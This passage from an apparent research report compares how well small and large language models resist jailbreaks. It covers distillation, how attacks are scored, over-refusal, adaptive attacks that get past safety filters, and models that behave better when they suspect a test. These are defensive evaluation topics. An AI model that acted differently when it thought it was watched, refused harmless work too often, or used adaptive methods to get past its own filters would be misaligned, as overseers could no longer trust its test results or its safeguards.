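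Some small models become easier to jailbreak when they reason. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched off and on. Under jailbreaks, the model responded safely 75.6% of the time without reasoning and 52.0% with it. Without jailbreaks, both figures were above 97%. On the b3 benchmark, reasoning also made the tiniest models less secure, but a model with 8 billion parameters is not tiny, so size may not fully explain the effect.

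*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more robustness to models that training had already made robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern. OpenAI had taught its o1 models to reason about safety rules, whereas a model that has learned to reason mainly about maths has less safety training to draw on. On this view, reasoning multiplies the benefit of safety training but can't replace it. A newer small model that reasons would then resist jailbreaks better than an older large one mostly when its developer has also improved its safety training.

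### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. If the student also acquires the teacher's robustness, a developer could make a large model safe and then use distillation to make smaller models safe with little extra work.

Training a model only to copy refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight models to imitate them. They then tested the trained models on 3,150 different prompts. Attacks on o1-mini itself succeeded 3.1% of the time.

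| Attack success rate | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

All three students moved away from the teacher, although the change for Llama could have been due to chance. Larger students also got worse, with the rate rising by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 for Qwen3 14B.

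Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quality of o1-mini's answers was part of the problem. About a third of the answers carefully discussed a sensitive subject without giving dangerous help, rather than plainly refusing. A student that copies such replies may learn to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When they removed these examples, the attack success rate fell for two of the three students. They also think the narrow training made the students forget some of their original safety training, and all three became worse at maths.

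Student models can copy a teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave safety rules to seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and recorded their reasoning, then removed the rules and trained six students (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the recorded reasoning.

The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers themselves, but they did not reliably produce safer students. A small teacher sometimes produced safer students than a larger one, but the 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its score on general tests when it learned from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

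Distillation added safer behaviour, but the students also kept some of their original behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang found that a student's unsafe answers were closer to what its original model would have produced than its safe answers were. When they generated eight answers and chose the one least like the original model's, the attack success rate fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

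Even students of the same teacher can differ in jailbreak resistance. Pal cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek in which one automated attack succeeded about 33% of the time against a 1.5-billion-parameter student and 55% against a 32-billion-parameter one. Distillation can also pass on weaknesses along with strengths. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred more easily between models after distillation, even when the training data contained no answers to harmful requests.

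### How small models depend on large ones

A large model can help train a small one without being its teacher, by writing attacks to train it on or judging which answers to reward. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI's GPT-Red supplied attacks for every tier of GPT-5.6. The four-cell formula includes this help in b, as it does synthetic data, even though the help depends on the large model.

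Measuring this dependence would require training the same small model twice, once with help from a large model and once with help from a small one. Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment comes closest, and it suggests that a large teacher matters more for keeping a student capable than for making it safe. They didn't vary the size of the attacker or the judge, and a large model may be harder to replace in those roles. A weak attacker finds only easy weaknesses, so the small model would train mostly against those.

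## Why a small model's score can mislead

Every comparison so far relies on a score for how often attacks succeed. A small model can score well for reasons that have little to do with resisting attackers, and sometimes its score understates its resistance. Some of these distortions favour small models and others favour large ones, so no single correction fixes them all.

### Useless answers

A weak model may not understand an elaborate attack, or it may comply and get the answer wrong. A judge that counts everything except a refusal as a successful attack makes such a model look more dangerous than it is, while a judge that requires a useful answer makes it look robust even when its safety training did nothing to stop the attack.

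*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the benchmark that OpenAI later adapted for its joint evaluation with Anthropic. The scoring combines willingness with ability, so only a specific and complete answer gets full marks. Experiments in the same paper showed that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, which helps explain why earlier automatic judges had overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula as

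score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A willing answer rated 2 and 3 scores 0.375, and a refusal always scores 0.

An invented example shows how usefulness can reverse a ranking:

| | Complies | Average usefulness when it complies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 |
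| Large model | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The small model complies more often, but an attacker gets more useful help from the large one. The overall score is the right one for estimating harm, while the compliance rate is more informative about whether newer training made a model better at refusing.

Nguyen and colleagues found real reversals of this kind when they tried eight attacks on open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests per model. One scoring method, keyword matching, counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In another, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged usefulness by the StrongREJECT criteria. These are the success rates of two attacks against Vicuna 7B, from 2023, and the newer Qwen3 8B:

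| | Vicuna, keywords | Qwen3, keywords | Vicuna, usefulness | Qwen3, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 78% | 72% | 32% | 50% |
| Repeated rewording | 98% | 100% | 64% | 4% |

Under the fictional-scenario attack, the newer model looks slightly more robust when scored by keywords but less robust when scored by usefulness, although the second gap is only nine requests. Under the rewording attack, keyword matching misses a very large difference between the models. The two methods' results differed most for attacks that translated requests into less common languages, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by keywords and 2.7% by usefulness. In 31 of 50 cases, the answer selected from Vicuna only translated the request back into English.

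A usefulness judge makes mistakes too, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check theirs against. Small error rates matter more when a test keeps the best of many responses. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly counting each response as a success, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one false success among 100 responses. Wang and colleagues also warn that small models often produce repetitive or garbled text in which an automatic judge may miss harm that a person would recognize.

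Researchers have measured how much usefulness Claude models lose when jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the tax as the fraction of its normal usefulness that a model loses when a jailbreak succeeds. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% after a successful jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost when jailbroken in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the request, and Opus 4.5 could decode some requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. But even the other jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy far more than that of Sonnet 4, an older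 and larger model.

A usefulness score would therefore make Haiku 4.5, the newer small model, look more resistant than it is. If it and Opus 4.6 complied equally often, these losses alone would make Opus 4.6's score about 1.4 times as high as Haiku's (0.923 / 0.669). That difference could reverse a close result, but it could not explain a tenfold gap. Even 1.4 may be too high, because some of Haiku's loss may come from refusals, which would presumably count as wrong answers here.

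A good check is to send harmless questions through the same jailbreak, roughly as Zhu and colleagues did. If a model can't answer those, we can't infer much about its safety training from its failure to give harmful help. For prompt injection, the equivalent is to have the user ask directly for the attacker's task, in a harmless setting, and see whether the model can do it.

### Refusing too much

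A model that becomes more cautious about everything will refuse more jailbreaks, but also more harmless requests. One way to separate caution from better judgment is to compare both rates on the logit scale:

D = logit(share of harmful requests handled safely) − logit(share of harmless requests refused)

When a model merely becomes more cautious, both shares rise and D stays about the same. When it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, D rises. Two results from earlier sections look very different by this measure:

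| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, biology | 94.6% | 1.1% | 7.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, biology | 98.5% | 4.2% | 7.31 |
| Haiku 4.5, coding | 66.6% | 11.3% | 2.75 |
| Haiku 5.5, coding | 84.3% | 1.1% | 6.18 |

GPT-6 Luna's improvement on biology requests is about what extra caution alone would produce. Haiku 5.5 became much better at telling malicious coding requests from permitted ones. D can't be compared between biology and coding, because it depends on how hard the requests are. It is also imprecise when a share is close to 0% or 100%.

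Over-refusal can favour either side of a comparison between a new small model and an old large one. The Llama 2 models and Haiku 3.5 were known for it, so some older models look more robust than they are. Among newer models, GPT-6 Luna may have benefited from it.

A test for over-refusal should include harmless requests that look like attacks, because a model that refuses anything worded like a jailbreak could still do well on ordinary harmless questions. OpenAI's first instruction-hierarchy experiment tested harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, and that was where the trained model refused too much.

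### Attacks that have aged

When testers choose attacks because they worked on older models, the test favours newer models. The prompts OpenAI built to get past earlier GPT models are an example. Published attacks may also be in a newer model's training data, which would add to its advantage.

When Google replayed injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attacker's odds of success were about 52 times lower against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0. With attacks that adapted to each model, the average success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, and the odds fell only about 12-fold. The old attacks made the improvement in odds look more than four times as large, though the two sets of attacks differed in other ways too. If a similar bias applied elsewhere, a new small model that appeared three times harder to attack than an old large one could actually be easier to attack.

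Adapting the attack mattered even more in tests of the filters that Anthropic runs around some of its models. Zhu and colleagues found that these filters stopped most fixed jailbreaks almost every time, but an automated attack that adjusted itself to the filter got past it 92% to 100% of the time, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's answers.

Training on known attacks doesn't necessarily protect a model against different ones. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training made small models more robust to attacks like those used in training but helped little against one that builds up over several messages. A small model trained on last year's published jailbreaks could therefore score very well on a benchmark made from them and still be easy to jailbreak over several messages.

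A fairer test develops attacks against both models, with equal effort, and then tries each set on both. These numbers are invented:

| | Success against old large model | Success against new small model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed on the old large model | 80% | 10% |
| Attacks developed on the new small model | 30% | 60% |

The new model looks far safer on the first set of attacks alone and far worse on the second alone. The best comparison is between the rates for attacks developed on each model itself, 80% and 60%.

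Equal effort matters because the number of attempts allowed can change the result even against the same model. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that the rewording attack beat the fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. When they allowed five responses for each attack and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, it trailed by 50 points.

An attacker with more attempts can also repeat the same request. Llama 2 7B gave no successful answers when given each of the 50 plain requests once. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each request, half of the requests produced at least one answer that the usefulness judge counted as a success.

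### Suspecting a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it is suspicious in a share a of conversations, its measured failure rate is

p = a × p(suspicious) + (1 − a) × p(unsuspicious)

A model's score is most misleading if the model never fails when it suspects a test. If p is its measured failure rate and a is the share of test conversations that make it suspicious, its failure rate in ordinary use is then p / (1 − a). Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion in 9% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, so its true failure rate could be up to 10% higher than measured, for example 5.5% instead of 5%. Opus 4.1 voiced suspicion less than a third as often, so its true rate could be at most about 3% higher. These corrections could change which model does better only if their scores were nearly tied. But a model may also be suspicious without saying so,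 and if half of the conversations made it suspicious, its true rate could be twice the measured one.

A model's score can mislead if it refuses because it notices signs of a test. This is less of a problem for crude jailbreaks than for simulated conversations. A real attacker's jailbreak often looks as artificial as a tester's, so a model that refuses because the request looks strange will probably refuse in ordinary use too. In a long simulated conversation or an agent task, clues such as an invented company or an implausible email may exist only in the test, so the model may not refuse in ordinary use.

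Newer models may be better than older ones at spotting clues that they are being tested, which would favour them in the comparison. However, a larger model may spot more of these clues than a smaller one of the same generation. A model could also comply more readily if it thinks nothing is at stake, which would make it look less resistant to jailbreaks than it is.

It helps to compare transcripts in which the model says it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't, but the less realistic scenarios may also be the easier ones. A better check is to run the same scenario in a crude version and a realistic one. If the model fails more often in the realistic version, the crude one understated its failure rate. Developers can also compare test results with the model's behavior in real conversations.

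### Filters around the model

A product can resist an attack because of the model or because of a filter. If the filter misses a share e of attacks and the model complies with a share m of those that reach it, the product's attack success rate is e × m. Suppose a large model complies with 40% of attacks and has a filter that misses 5%, while a small model complies with 10% and has no filter. Attacks succeed 2% of the time against the large model's product and 10% of the time against the small model's, although the large model itself is four times as likely to comply. If an attacker learns to get past the filter 95% of the time, attacks on the large model's product succeed 38% of the time.

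Developers don't always give every model tier the same filters. Of the five Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had Anthropic's filters against dangerous biology requests, and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 did not. A test of the products would therefore have put Haiku 4.5 at a disadvantage against the larger models of its generation, but not against the older Sonnet 4. Small models that run on a phone or laptop often have no strong filter because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the device has too little computing power for one.

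A filter can favour a small model too. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Haiku 4.5 was the easiest of three models to attack without filters and the hardest with them.

The obvious check is to run the same attacks with and without filters, but usually only the developer can do that. Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a filter or the model stopped an attack by recording how it failed, because a filter may return an error or a standard notice where a model would write its own refusal. A developer could help by publishing how many attacks each layer stopped.

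### Undisclosed sizes

Because the sizes of commercial models are secret, the "small" model in a comparison may be larger than people assume, or the "large" one smaller. Researchers have tried to estimate sizes from what the models have memorized.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) asked models to supply the next word in passages from 37 well-known texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models memorize such texts better. He calibrated the method on 19 open-weight models and used it to estimate a minimum size for commercial ones. This minimum can be far too low, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true parameter count for 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size.

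Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model has to store such facts, because it can't work them out by reasoning. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and Li used this trend to estimate the sizes of commercial models:

| | Nikolić's minimum | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
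|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no figure | 584 billion | 183 billion to 1.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no figure | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

The intervals are wide because, by Li's trend, a difference of five percentage points in accuracy corresponds to a factor of about two in size. Taken literally, the estimates make Sonnet 5 more than twice as large as Opus 4.8, the supposedly larger model in this report's first example. Li doesn't read them literally, because newer Opus models more often answer "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts, and the test scores that the same as a lack of knowledge. Such answers make a model look smaller than it is, but they are different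 from refusing harmless requests for safety reasons.

The two methods can also give opposite results on whether a newer model is larger or smaller. Nikolić's minimum size estimate rises from 35 billion parameters for Haiku 3.5 to 49 billion for Haiku 4.5. On Li's test, accuracy falls by 7.2 points between the same models, which would imply that Haiku 4.5 is just over a third the size of Haiku 3.5.

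Li's first version gave much higher size estimates for the top models. The critique *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* identified a scoring inconsistency and many ambiguous questions, and correcting both cut the largest estimates from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and showed that the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different reasonable scoring choices. The estimates in the table come from a revised version that addresses these criticisms, but they still depend on how the test treats "I don't know" answers.

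A newer flagship isn't necessarily larger than an older one. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4o about 200 billion, based partly on GPT-4o's higher speed and lower price. He warned that the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two. He thought models had shrunk partly because developers were training smaller models for longer and using distillation, and he expected later models to grow again. So when OpenAI compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, the "large" model was probably much smaller than GPT-4.

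Small tiers can also grow between generations. Nikolić estimates that Google's Flash tier has at least 104 billion parameters in Gemini 2.5 and at least 405 billion in a preview of Gemini 3. He notes that a change in architecture could also explain the higher estimate.

Price alone is an even weaker guide to a model's size. Willison reported that Haiku 5.5's price per token is a tenth of Haiku 4.5's for shorter prompts and rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens, though the model's size doesn't change. Haiku 5.5 also uses about 1.25 times as many tokens for the same text, so a short prompt costs about an eighth of what it would with Haiku 4.5. Its lower rate exactly matches GPT-6 Luna's, so competition may have influenced it as much as the cost of running the model.

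Uncertainty about size matters less if size has only a modest effect on robustness. If γ is the change in the attacker's log-odds for a tenfold increase in size, the measured effect of a new generation is

b = effect of training + γ × log₁₀(new size / old size)

The Qwen3 safety-training experiment suggested a γ of about −0.60, and Qwen2.5's answers to plain biology requests gave −1.10. With these values, a hidden fourfold increase in size would change b by −0.36 to −0.66, enough to account for a small improvement between generations. But the attacker's odds on the Gray Swan benchmark fell 65-fold between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, and even with the steeper slope, explaining that drop would take about a 6,000-fold increase in size. This estimate is rough because both slopes come from open-weight models on other tests, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for size to explain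 the drop.
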